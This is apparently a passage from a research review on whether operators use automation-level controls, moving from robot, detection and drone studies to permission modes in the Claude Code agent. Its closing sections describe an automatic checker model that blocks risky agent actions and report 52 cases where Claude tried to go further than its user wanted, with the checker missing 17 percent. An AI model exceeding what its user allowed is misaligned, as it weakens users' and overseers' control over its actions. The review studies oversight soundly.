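| Reported workload (out of 100) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

When people could change the level with the button, they finished faster than at either fixed level and had as few collisions as the robot did on its own. This is good evidence that operators can use a level control well. Defenders of adaptable automation had hoped for this result, which the Idaho experiments didn't produce.

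*Human-initiative variable autonomy*, a companion paper by Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, examines how operators used the button. They switched 9.8 times per run on average, or about once every 42 seconds in a run of about seven minutes. They spent 63 percent of the time in autonomous mode and the rest in manual. About three quarters of them made fewer than 11 switches. One operator made 37, taking over at almost every corner because he felt the robot handled corners badly. Without him, the average would have been 8.5.

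The course didn't require this much switching. An operator who normally let the robot drive needed to switch only four times, taking over and handing back on each pass through the noisy stretch. From watching the runs, the researchers concluded that operators have a preferred level and leave it when the robot is doing badly or when they expect trouble, for example by handing over just before the cards appear. Most operators preferred the autonomous level, but a smaller group drove mainly by hand and another split their time evenly.

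The researchers found no significant correlation between how often people switched and how long they took to finish, and inferred that people also switched for reasons unrelated to performance. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), which tested a robot that could also start the change, repeats this point. But the researchers reported a correlation of −0.43, which would normally count as significant with 23 people (p is about 0.04). So the people who switched more may have finished a little faster. That still wouldn't show that switching made them faster, since better drivers may also be readier to switch.

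Much of the heavy use was probably due to how easy it was to switch. A set of cards took about 39 seconds, while handing over to the robot took only a button press and a click on the map. Kirlik's helicopter pilots, by contrast, could spend as long setting the autopilot as doing the typing it was meant to free them for.

The experiment also encouraged switching in other ways. Participants couldn't begin until they had completed a training course three times without a collision while coping with both the noise and the cards. The best performers won a gift voucher. In pilot tests, people told to do both tasks as well as they could had ignored the cards or guessed, so the researchers told participants in the experiment to prioritize the cards. This makes it a fair test of whether people can switch well, but a poor guide to how often someone would switch on an eight-hour shift.

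### A task where one choice would have been enough

Free choice worked less well for the 36 undergraduates in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018). The students watched for lines on a screen and listened for tones, and had to pick out those slightly shorter than the rest. An automatic detector that was right 90 percent of the time could help them. Each task had 80 lines and tones and lasted about 80 minutes.

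The students could choose among four levels, separately for lines and tones, and could change level as often as they liked:

1. The student answers without help.
2. The student answers, sees the detector's answer, and can then change their own.
3. The student leads on signals from the left, as at level 2, and the detector leads on signals from the right, as at level 4.
4. The detector answers, and the student has three seconds to veto.

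The operators used more automation when they had more to do. They spent 41 percent of the time at level 4 when responsible for both lines and tones, compared with 30 percent when responsible for only one. They spent hardly any time at level 3. Thropp and colleagues think working out a strategy for level 3 took too much effort, which fits the Air Force laboratory's finding that people do worse when linked jobs have different levels of automation.

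Half of the students had scored high on a questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks, and half had scored low. The low scorers spent 44 percent of their time at level 4 and 14 percent at level 1, while the high scorers spent 29 percent at level 4 and 30 percent at level 1. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, though it would fit the idea that people who find it harder to divide their attention hand over more of the work. The low scorers also tended to change level more often, but that difference wasn't significant either.

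In a second experiment, 32 other students did the same tasks at a fixed level, either 2 or 4, and generally detected the signals better than the students who could choose. Thropp and colleagues suggest that the students who could choose were distracted by the selector, didn't notice when they needed more help, or kept to a style they liked that wasn't the most effective. These explanations are close to three of those given for non-use in the earlier sections, and the experiment doesn't show which of them applied.

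The comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because it is between two different groups of people and Thropp and colleagues report no statistical test of it. Students in the first experiment could also work without any help, while everyone in the second had the detector's answers.

Judging by their scores, students in the first experiment seem to have had another problem, which has little to do with how often they switched levels. Thropp and colleagues measure detection with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a person tells targets from non-targets more reliably. A detector that correctly identifies 90 percent of targets and 90 percent of non-targets has a d′ of about 2.6. With the detector's help, the students scored only 1.25 on the lines when handling both tasks. They would have scored about twice as high by choosing level 4 at the start and never vetoing anything.

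A fixed level didn't solve this problem, since students in the second experiment scored only 1.37 on the lines, worse than the detector alone. They scored 2.84 on the tones, slightly better than the detector alone.

For the lines, the ideal operator would have chosen a level once at the start and then left the selector alone for 80 minutes. A researcher counting switches would have recorded this as non-use.

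Counting clicks would have been just as misleading, because neither "agree" nor "veto" changed the level. At level 4, students in the first experiment clicked one of the two buttons 12 times on average in the listening tasks and 8 times in the visual ones. Clicking "agree" did nothing, because the detector's answer stood anyway, and clicking "veto" changed only one answer.

### What drone operators liked and what they chose

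In one of the Air Force laboratory's drone simulations, participants could use a separate window to change the automation level of an image-analysis task at any time. Ruff and Calhoun report a very strong link between the level people chose and their personality. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which the system acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones chose a medium level, at which it waited for their consent.

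This is the same choice as between (c) and (b). If personality largely determines it, many operators may pick a level that suits them and stay there, much as Chiou's participants had a preferred level. Personal preference would be a poor reason to choose (c) in a storm. But a correlation with personality doesn't show how often operators changed the level.

Participants took slightly longer to analyse the images when they set the level with the selector than when the computer adjusted it for them, but they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display. Ruff and Calhoun think setting the level may itself help keep people alert.

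A more ambitious design offered four ways of controlling a drone, from flying it by hand with a stick and throttle to calling a play aloud. Nineteen drone operators tried a demonstration and gave it favourable ratings and comments. Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control*, then extended the design to several drones. Pilots and video gamers used this version for 90 minutes each while thinking aloud, then filled in questionnaires. They found it promising but thought it needed to be more flexible and easier to use.

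Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, add that participants wanted to use several control modes within a single task. This somewhat supports the critics of levels. An operator who steers by hand while a play manages the rest of the flight isn't at any one of the four levels, so that way of working wouldn't be recorded by counting switches between them.

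These evaluations measured opinions, which are a poor substitute for counts of use because an operator can like having four modes and still fly a whole mission in one of them. The later IMPACT trials recorded what operators used, but mainly the methods they used to give commands.

In one of the modes between the two extremes, the operator uses the stick and throttle to bend a line that extends from the drone's symbol on the map, and the drone then flies along it. Drawing a path usually took less than a minute, and Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this saved 90 percent of the attention that flying the path by hand would have required. A minute of drawing would therefore replace about ten minutes of flying. That is well worth the time on a long flight, but useless to an operator who will be busy for only ten seconds.

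### When people switch and when they don't

The table sets these results beside the ones from earlier sections.

| Study | What changed during the task | Use of the level control |
|---|---|---|
| Chiou and colleagues, robot in a maze, 23 people | Sensor noise and extra work for the operator, twice each in seven minutes | 9.8 switches per run, with 63 percent of the time on autonomous |
| Olatunji and colleagues, home-care robot, 20 people | The robot sometimes got stuck or went to the wrong place | 12 people switched, about twice per trial |
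| Kirlik, helicopter, 5 pilots | Messages to type, about every 40 seconds | Two pilots almost always on autopilot, one almost always on manual, two used both |
| Lee and Moray, pasteurisation plant | One subsystem failed from time to time | Changes were rare within a session |
| Gao and Lee, similar plant, 24 people | The automation developed faults | Most people spent all of a four-minute trial on automatic, or none of it |
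| Thropp and colleagues, lines and tones, 36 people | Nothing within a task, but some tasks were harder than others | 30 percent of the time at the veto level with one task, 41 percent with two |

Some trained operators change the level often, so it is not true in general that operators seldom change it. In the maze experiment, trained people changed the level more than once a minute and performed better as a result. Trained participants in the experiments by Harris and colleagues also switched levels and benefited.

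Operators seem to change the level often when two conditions are met. The better level changes during the task in a way the operator can see, such as when a robot gets stuck against a wall, and changing the level takes only a second or two. Both conditions held for the maze and the home-care robot. The helicopter pilots often had reason to change the level, but their control was slow, and none of them switched to suit the typing. The students could change the level quickly but had little reason to do so more than once per task.

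The pasteurisation plant fits this pattern less well, because people rarely changed their settings even though switching was easy and subsystems did fail. One possible reason is that a fault in a plant is less obvious than a stuck robot, since tank volumes and temperatures drift slowly and the operator can often compensate without changing the level of autonomy. Another is the reluctance to switch that Gao and Lee represent as a threshold. The studies differ in too many ways to tell from the table which explanation is right.

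Training and instructions also differed. Chiou's participants practised to a set standard and knew that the experiment was about switching. None of these studies tested people with much less recent practice, such as someone who last used the selector in a training course six months earlier.

Researchers could fairly easily test how much the speed of the control matters by repeating the maze experiment and giving half of the participants a menu that takes eight seconds instead of the button. If those people stopped switching, that would strongly support Kirlik. If they kept switching nearly as often, the visible trouble in the maze would better explain the switching.

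### The reasons operators give

These studies have more information on why people switched than on why they didn't. Operators gave few reasons for leaving a control alone or keeping to one way of working, and those reasons were mostly informal.

*They trusted themselves.* Students in both of Thropp's groups said they generally trusted their own decisions but found an accurate aid's suggestions reassuring. This would explain why they used level 2 heavily, where they answered first and the detector then showed its answer. Thropp and colleagues don't report how many students said this. In one of the experiments described by Dzindolet and colleagues, nearly a quarter of the people gave a similar reason, but they were explaining a choice about payment.

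*Switching was demanding or awkward.* In informal conversations with the experimenters, Chiou's participants called the version with the button "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it, though the researchers again don't say how many. The workload ratings partly support this, since people rated free switching as harder than autonomous driving but easier than driving by hand. The pilots and gamers who asked for a more flexible drone interface were also describing a kind of awkwardness, either while using the interface or soon afterwards.

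Most people left the home-care robot's level of autonomy alone during the simple task, perhaps because they saw no need to change it. That reason is an inference, since participants didn't state it.

Neither Chiou nor Thropp reports any operator saying they forgot they could change the level, but these experiments gave people very little chance to forget. In the maze, the button was on the joypad and the experimenters had just explained what it was for. Thropp and colleagues suggest that some students may not have recognised when they needed more help, but this is the researchers' guess.

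Even if researchers had asked every operator carefully, the answers would be weak evidence about causes. An operator who never thought of the selector during the storm may sincerely say afterwards that it wasn't needed, because the flight went well enough. Someone who found the selector confusing may prefer not to tell its designer. Nobody who made 37 switches in a few minutes could accurately recall the reason for each.

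Operators can sincerely give a bad reason for their choice. Thropp's students said they trusted their own decisions, even though on the lines their decisions were far worse than the detector's. That trust may well explain what they did, but a designer who gave them less automation because of it would have made their results worse.

What people say in advance isn't much more reliable. Before the experiment, Thropp and colleagues asked 303 undergraduates how much computer help they would want in an imaginary detection task. Those with low attentional control asked for 67.5 percent on average and those with high attentional control for 61.5 percent, a small but significant difference. When 36 of them did a real task, the levels the two groups chose no longer differed significantly, though with so few people that may be due to chance.

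Recordings can make operators' answers more useful. Chiou and colleagues replayed the runs and found that most collisions in manual driving happened while people were working on the cards, so they didn't have to rely on anyone remembering or admitting it. A researcher could pause a replay at each missed chance to change the level and ask what the operator was attending to. Before mentioning the selector, the researcher should ask which controls the operator could have used. Operators who don't name the selector have probably forgotten it, while those who do knew it was there but may not have thought of it during the storm.

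## How often operators speak to the system or question it

Operators may neglect the microphone and the query feature for the same reasons they neglect a level selector, so these features offer another test of the rival explanations, even though neither changes the drone's level of autonomy. In one trial, the same operators ignored the microphone for one purpose and relied on it for another, which helps distinguish between those reasons.

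### Calling plays by mouse, touch or speech

That trial was the second of two that the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran with its IMPACT control station and published in 2017. In both, one operator sat at four screens and directed several unmanned vehicles defending a simulated military base. When a chat message reported a problem, such as an unidentified boat, the operator called one or more plays to deal with it. The operator could call a play by using the mouse, touching the screen, or pressing a foot pedal and speaking into a headset, and all three methods had the same effect.

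| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Operators analysed | 6 | 8 |
| Vehicles | 6 | 12 |
| Plays available | 13 | 25 |
| Time on the task | One 20-minute mission | Two 60-minute missions |
| Words the speech system knew | 84 | 322 |
| Word error rate for valid phrases | 21.95% | 23.38% |
| Use of speech for plays | Two operators | 3 of 388 calls |
| Use of touch for plays | One operator, who completed none | None |

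Before the first mission, the operators practised calling four plays with each method. When free to choose, they mostly used the mouse. Only two spoke their plays, and they still confirmed each one with a mouse click. Operators complained that they sometimes had to touch an icon three times before it registered, or repeat a spoken command several times. Some also said they didn't know the spoken vocabulary well enough. But the operators who were security staff liked the idea of speech, because the commands resembled the dispatch calls they made at work. When a play went through correctly, the average times for mouse and speech differed by only 2.5 seconds.

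The researchers then tried to improve both methods. They expanded the vocabulary so that operators could phrase commands more naturally, and they fitted a larger touchscreen. They also enlarged the play icons from 6.35 to 7.94 millimetres across, still only about half the 15.2 millimetres that a US military standard recommends. Training now took a full day.

All eight operators in the second trial had relevant military experience, and six had flown unmanned aircraft. They called 388 plays in a combined 16 hours, or about one every two and a half minutes each. They made three of these calls by voice and none by touch. Two operators who spoke a play didn't confirm it immediately. They left its window open while they called other plays before eventually closing it, so these spoken plays took 14 minutes on average.

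The second word error rate was slightly worse than the first, according to the researchers' figures, although they describe it as slightly better. If errors were independent, a 23 percent error rate would mean that the system recognized every word of a six-word command, such as "air surveillance at the flight line", only about one time in five. Errors tend to cluster, and software can sometimes make sense of a command with one wrong word, so the operators probably did better than that. But across everything they said, including phrases the system wasn't built to accept, the error rate was 34 percent.

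Poor design therefore explains a good deal, especially for touch. But one operator said that after starting with the mouse, it made no sense to switch to another method. A better speech system might not have persuaded this person, because the mouse was already good enough.

Habit doesn't fully explain the operators' behavior, though. The second trial offered several ways to call a play with the mouse, and operators differed in which they used. Seven of the eight used a menu that opened when they right-clicked a place or vehicle on the map and showed only the plays that made sense there. Three called plays from a list of tasks, two of them as their main method, and three others relied mainly on a panel of play icons.

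### Why the same operators spoke their questions

During the second trial, the commander also sent questions by chat, such as how long it would take to set up a show of force at one of the gates. The operator could work out the answer from the displays or ask the software a question aloud, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. The software replied in speech and text.

For these questions, the operators got most of the information they needed by speaking, despite the poor recognition. Several said they found this useful. The researchers don't give an exact count, but the contrast with plays is still large, since only three of the 388 plays were spoken.

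The main difference is probably how much work speech saves. Calling a play from the map takes a right-click and a choice from a short menu. Answering the commander's question by hand means finding the vehicles that could do the job and comparing their travel times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spoken attempt takes 5 seconds and works half the time, so speaking takes 10 seconds on average. Speaking would then be slower than using the mouse to call a play, if that takes 4 seconds, but faster than looking up an answer, if that takes 40.

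An earlier flight demonstration fits this explanation. Operators who called drone plays aloud reacted faster, because speech let them skip some cumbersome menus. IMPACT's map menu was quick enough to remove most of that advantage.

Two smaller differences between questions and plays may also matter, although the trial didn't test them. A play needs a location, which is often easier to point at than to name, whereas the operator could more or less repeat the commander's question. A misheard question also does little harm, since the operator gets a useless answer and can ask again, but a spoken play isn't finished until the operator has checked and confirmed it.

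The result is much less informative about how often operators ask questions unprompted. The commander expected answers, and training had covered how to deal with such messages, so the operators were choosing how to get information they had to get anyway.

### When people ask for reasons

The first studies of whether people ask a system for its reasons were about expert systems, which are programs that give advice using knowledge collected from specialists. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could explain its advice. Dhaliwal, in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, notes that people came to assume all such programs should do the same. This assumption led to a lot of research on how to produce explanations, but there was much less evidence about why anyone would use them.

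Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed studies of explanation use and concluded that explanations matter to users when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to do their part of the work. An operator who sees the drone turn north towards the rescue helicopter will want to know why, but one who would have chosen the same detour has little reason to ask. If operators ask few questions, it may therefore be because the system's behaviour mostly made sense to them.

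*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* reports a field experiment with 41 users of a personal financial planning system, who used explanations more when they had to help solve the problem. If this carries over to drones, operators should ask more questions at (b), where they have to approve each detour, than at (c). A study that counted questions would then also need to record the level of autonomy.

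The two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues resemble the drone operator's job more closely. Students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each mission. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and the importance of each varied between missions. Conditions along the route, such as rain, also mattered. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 80 percent of the time.

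The basic display showed how much weight the adviser gave each factor. The fuller explanation also showed which vehicle it rated higher on each factor and how it had calculated the scores, so a careful student could notice that it had missed the rain. In one set of 50 missions, students could choose between the two displays.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
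| How they got the fuller explanation | Chose a display on every mission, before seeing the advice | Could click a button at any time during the mission |
| Missions on which they chose it | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 (16%) | 21 (24%) |
| Students who always chose it | 4 (5%) | 12 (14%) |

On average, the students chose the fuller explanation on 41 percent of missions. In the first experiment, they rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 before choosing. Missions on which they chose the fuller explanation had an average rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others. In the second experiment, 63 percent of those who used the fuller explanation at least once said they had based their choice on difficulty.

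Risk made little difference to how often students asked for the fuller explanation. They asked for it on 40 percent of high-risk missions, where a wrong choice reduced their bonus payment more, and on 37 percent of low-risk ones, a gap that wasn't significant. An operator who responds to difficulty but not to risk may accept an easy-looking route near a helicopter without checking it. But professional operators might behave differently, because losing part of a bonus is a weak substitute for that kind of danger.

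Being able to choose did not improve the students' overall accuracy. In both experiments, students who could choose accepted good advice more often than with the basic display alone, but they were no better at rejecting bad advice. Always showing the fuller explanation didn't significantly improve overall accuracy either. Its benefits appeared only when Tatasciore and colleagues combined these results with four of their earlier studies. Across all the studies, always showing it improved accuracy, sped up correct decisions and reduced reported workload. Accuracy improved because participants accepted good advice more often, not because they caught more errors.

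These results only partly support the idea that students were sensible to leave the explanation closed. Students mostly asked when they thought they needed help, and lost little accuracy by not asking more often. But the combined results suggest that the fuller display usually saves time and effort, so anyone who kept the explanation closed to avoid extra work may have misjudged it.

Advice that looks wrong is one of the best reasons to ask for an explanation, but students in the first experiment had to choose a display before they saw the adviser's recommendation. In the second experiment they could see the recommendation first, yet they used the fuller explanation only slightly more often. The bad advice may not have looked odd, because mistakes such as a missing factor or a wrong number are hard to notice without the explanation.

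### An experiment with more requests

People asked for information more often in an earlier experiment by Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), reported in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*. Tatasciore and colleagues report that participants chose high transparency on 68 percent of trials. These participants were about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, but they decided faster and reported more trust.

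The workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018) contain an early account of this work, covering 36 students. A planning program proposed two ways of using unmanned vehicles to watch over a set of sites, and each student had to choose the better one or reject both. The program showed the facts it had used, what it inferred from them, and what it predicted would happen, each in a separate tab.

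Students who could open the tabs as they wished took about 15 percent less time than those who went through everything in order. They were right on 55 percent of decisions, compared with 51 percent, but the difference could easily be due to chance. According to the account, they also found the system much easier to use, but the two groups' usability ratings were nearly the same and the difference wasn't significant. The evidence for faster decisions and higher trust is stronger.

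The gap between 68 and 41 percent probably has more to do with the tasks than with the people. The lowest setting in the early account gave the program's decision with no explanation, so a student who wanted even the basic facts had to ask for them. Tatasciore's basic display already showed how the adviser weighed the factors. The planning task also seems to have been harder, since students got nearly half the answers wrong. This fits the finding that people ask more when a mission looks difficult.

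It also means that a designer can raise the number of questions by hiding useful information and lower it by putting that information on the main screen, so neither figure shows how often operators naturally ask.

### How the effort of asking changes the count

Gregor and Benbasat also concluded that people won't use explanations if getting them takes "too much" effort. Mao's 1995 dissertation, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, tested the effect of easier access. It compared two versions of an expert system for financial analysis that held the same information. One provided explanations through hypertext links, and the other used conventional text. The participants were 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students.

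With the links, both groups requested more "deep" explanations, which give the specialist knowledge behind the advice, and made more accurate decisions. This is a cleaner test of the effect of effort than comparing a slow helicopter autopilot with a robot that people could switch at the press of a button, because Mao kept the information the same and changed how people reached it. It also shows that people may ask for few explanations because the system is poorly designed, even when asking would help them.

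Easier access also changed what people asked. "How" questions, about how the system reached its conclusion, made up about 28 percent of deep requests with conventional text and 42 percent with hypertext. Experts asked a much higher share of "how" questions than novices did, and a lower share of "why" questions, about the justification for a conclusion. A researcher who counted only "why" questions would therefore underestimate how much the experts wanted to know.

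A link makes an explanation easier to reach, but operators still have to read it. In a pilot study, Tatasciore and colleagues found people more reluctant than expected to choose the fuller explanation, so they made it appear immediately and with little clutter. Students still did not choose it on most missions. On a real control station, where the explanation might cover part of the map or take several seconds to load, operators would probably ask for it even less often.

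Alternatively, a system can show its reasons without waiting for a question. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) chose this approach because drone missions leave operators little time to ask. When a drone changed its behaviour, an explanation appeared automatically, for instance that the drone had detected mist and was flying lower and slower to see better.

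In an early exercise, 26 students watched recordings of missions with several drones. When several events happened at once, 83 percent of the students couldn't understand or check them all. The designers then limited detailed explanations to decisions in which the drone had low confidence. For other decisions, they only coloured the border of the drone's information box.

This reduces the amount to read, but it depends on the drone detecting when it may be wrong. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. If a drone rates a mistake like that as high-confidence, the operator gets only a coloured border when a detailed explanation would be most useful.

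Designers can also put more on the main screen. Users of IMPACT's task manager told Frost and colleagues that they wanted important details without opening each task. The redesigned version has a bar under each task's icon that shows how many of its steps are complete. Operators will presumably open the detailed window less often, even if they know more about their tasks. Someone who counted only clicks on that window would see a drop in use and miss the improvement.

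### Which explanations of non-use fit

Forgetting explains little of this. Operators who hardly ever spoke a play used the same microphone to ask questions, so they knew it was there. Tatasciore's two experiments also provide a rough test. Students in the first had to choose a display on every mission, so they couldn't forget the option, while students in the second had to remember the button themselves. If forgetting were common, use should have been lower in the second experiment, but it was 43 percent, compared with 39 percent in the first. More students never used the option in the second experiment, though that difference could be due to chance. The experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody had to remember the button for more than a few hours.

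Poor design clearly explains why touch failed in the first trial, and Mao's results show that awkward access can suppress useful questions. But poor design can't be the whole explanation for speech, since operators put up with the same unreliable recogniser when they had questions. They seem to have found speech worth the trouble when it replaced a long search but not when it replaced two clicks, which fits well with Kirlik's argument about the effort of switching.

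The requests for explanations fit Kirlik's argument less well. Asking more on difficult missions is sensible, but ignoring risk when deciding whether to ask is harder to defend. A fifth of Tatasciore's students never opened the fuller explanation when they were free to choose, so they couldn't find out from experience whether it would have helped them.

The popularity of IMPACT's map menu only slightly supports the view that levels of autonomy are the wrong thing to adjust, because nobody in these studies chose between a map tool and a level selector.

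The IMPACT results suggest comparing the effort of changing a drone's level of autonomy with the work the change would save its operator. An operator who can approve a detour with one click has little reason to move a single drone to (c), but might well use even a fairly clumsy selector to move all twelve at once in a storm.

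## How users of AI agents set what the agent may do alone

An AI agent that writes software may ask its user for approval dozens of times a day. Changing one setting can remove most of those requests, so the change is worth the effort far more often than it was for the helicopter pilots. If operators neglect autonomy-level controls mainly because switching isn't worth the trouble, we would expect them to use this one often.

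An agent here is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Most published figures are about Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Its user counts as the operator because they are responsible for what the agent does.

### Five controls and one bug

Suppose a web shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent has to read the payment code, edit two files, install a missing package, run the tests and upload the fix to the team's shared repository.

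| Control | What the programmer sees |
|---|---|
| Approval for each action | The agent reads the code freely, then stops with a request before each edit, installation, test run and upload |
| Approval of a plan | The agent lists its steps before changing anything, and the programmer accepts the list or sends it back |
| Standing permission | The programmer answers the first request to run the tests with "don't ask again". Later test runs go ahead, but other commands still need approval |
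| Full automatic approval | The agent does the whole job without a pause, and the programmer can watch or read about it afterwards |
| Interruption | The programmer sees the agent editing the wrong file, stops it and explains the mistake |

Programmers change the agent's level of autonomy only when they grant standing permission or turn on full automatic approval. A programmer who approves a command, rejects a plan or interrupts the agent is working within the current level, like the drone operator who answers route requests at (b). Full automatic approval is closest to (d), because commands run immediately and an interruption helps only if the programmer notices the problem in time.

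Claude Code originally asked by default for approval before every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That article also introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether the agent may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. The second model compares most other actions, including shell commands, with what the user asked for. It would probably let the tests run, but block an upload to the main version of the shop's code if the programmer hadn't requested it.

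After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approvals go back to the user, so this part of the design is adaptive automation.

Users can switch between modes in Claude Code by pressing Shift and Tab, which is about as quick as pressing the button in the robot maze. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. When users give a dot a goal, they also decide which apps it can reach and which actions it may take without asking. Miller would probably approve of making these limits part of the order.

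### Levels named after the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after what the user does. The table applies them to the payment bug.

| Level | The user's role | How the bug gets fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer plans and leads the work, and the agent helps when asked or suggests code |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the steps, and the programmer can take over the agent's share at any time |
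| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the programmer's views, and the programmer can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the programmer can only read the log or shut it down |

("Operator" is narrower here than in the drone example, where the operator remains responsible at every level.)

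Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A company can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Bradshaw and colleagues separated self-directedness from self-sufficiency for much the same reason. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, already uses Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

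Each level, though, covers both who plans the work and who has to approve it. When the user has to approve each action, Claude Code still plans the fix itself, as an agent would at level 3 or 4, but the need for approval is typical of level 1. Critics of levels would expect some setups not to fit a single level.

The proposed way of measuring an agent's level also mixes autonomy with capability. Testers would run the agent without help, then add user involvement until it succeeded often enough. An agent designed to work alone that kept failing would get a lower level than an equally independent agent that succeeded.

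Feng and colleagues mostly leave the choice of level to the company that builds the agent, though at level 4 users can specify in advance which actions need their approval. The scale therefore describes what users might be offered, not whether they would adjust it.

### What changes with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed published figures. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent.

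More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed.

That explanation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions could have other causes. Experienced users may set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. They may also let the agent work for longer, which gives them more chances to interrupt each turn even if they watch no more closely. Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

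The technology news site The Decoder points out that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of work steps pass without intervening. They may still interrupt most sessions, because small rates add up over many turns. If each turn is independent, the chance of at least one interruption in a 20-turn session is 85 percent at an interruption rate of 9 percent per turn, and 64 percent at a rate of 5 percent.

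People mostly interrupted the agent for reasons related to the task. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7 percent came from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the code. This fits the view that operators think about the work and seldom about the level of autonomy. But Claude classified the interruptions from the records, and nobody asked the users why they interrupted.

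Anthropic also examined its API, the service customers use to build Claude into their own software. A person was involved in 87 percent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Tatasciore's students did the reverse, asking for more help from the display when a mission looked difficult, perhaps because they had one decision to make, whereas a complex software job has too many steps for anyone to approve one by one. Claude also estimated human involvement, and Anthropic's checks showed that it sometimes reported a person where there was none, so both percentages are probably too high.

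### Whether experienced users are the same people

People who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, so none of this shows that any particular person gave the agent more autonomy over time.

The study covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it was published on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged almost five a day, including weekends. These people used the agent unusually heavily, and those who disliked working with it had probably stopped long before reaching that many sessions.

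An example with invented numbers shows how much the average use of automatic approval could rise just because some users leave. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users choose automatic approval in 45 percent of their sessions, and the other 80 choose it in 14 percent. If they all have the same number of sessions, the average is about 20 percent. If only the first 20 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the average rises to 45 percent, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

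Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". That may be right, though Anthropic warns that the original default pushed new users towards manual approval. But to separate trust from selection, it would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th. A larger sample wouldn't necessarily help. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

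Selection also affects comparisons between modes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more code submissions. These users may already have been more productive programmers, or may have had more routine work to hand over.

The same announcement compares sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

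### Approval by habit

In the same announcement, from August 2026, Anthropic says users approve 97 percent of permission requests. In an earlier account of how it built auto mode, the company gave the figure as 93 percent. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents.

Nearly all the commands may be fine, so the 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without looking. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a command does, and they may send one back just to improve it. Finding out whether people look requires a test with commands they ought to refuse.

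Anthropic had an outside research company run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a routine request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

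The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, these factors probably don't fully explain such a low refusal rate. The low rate also weakens the distinction between Feng's levels 4 and 5, because someone who approves everything is little more than an observer.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go further than its user wanted, the automatic checker missed 17 percent. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

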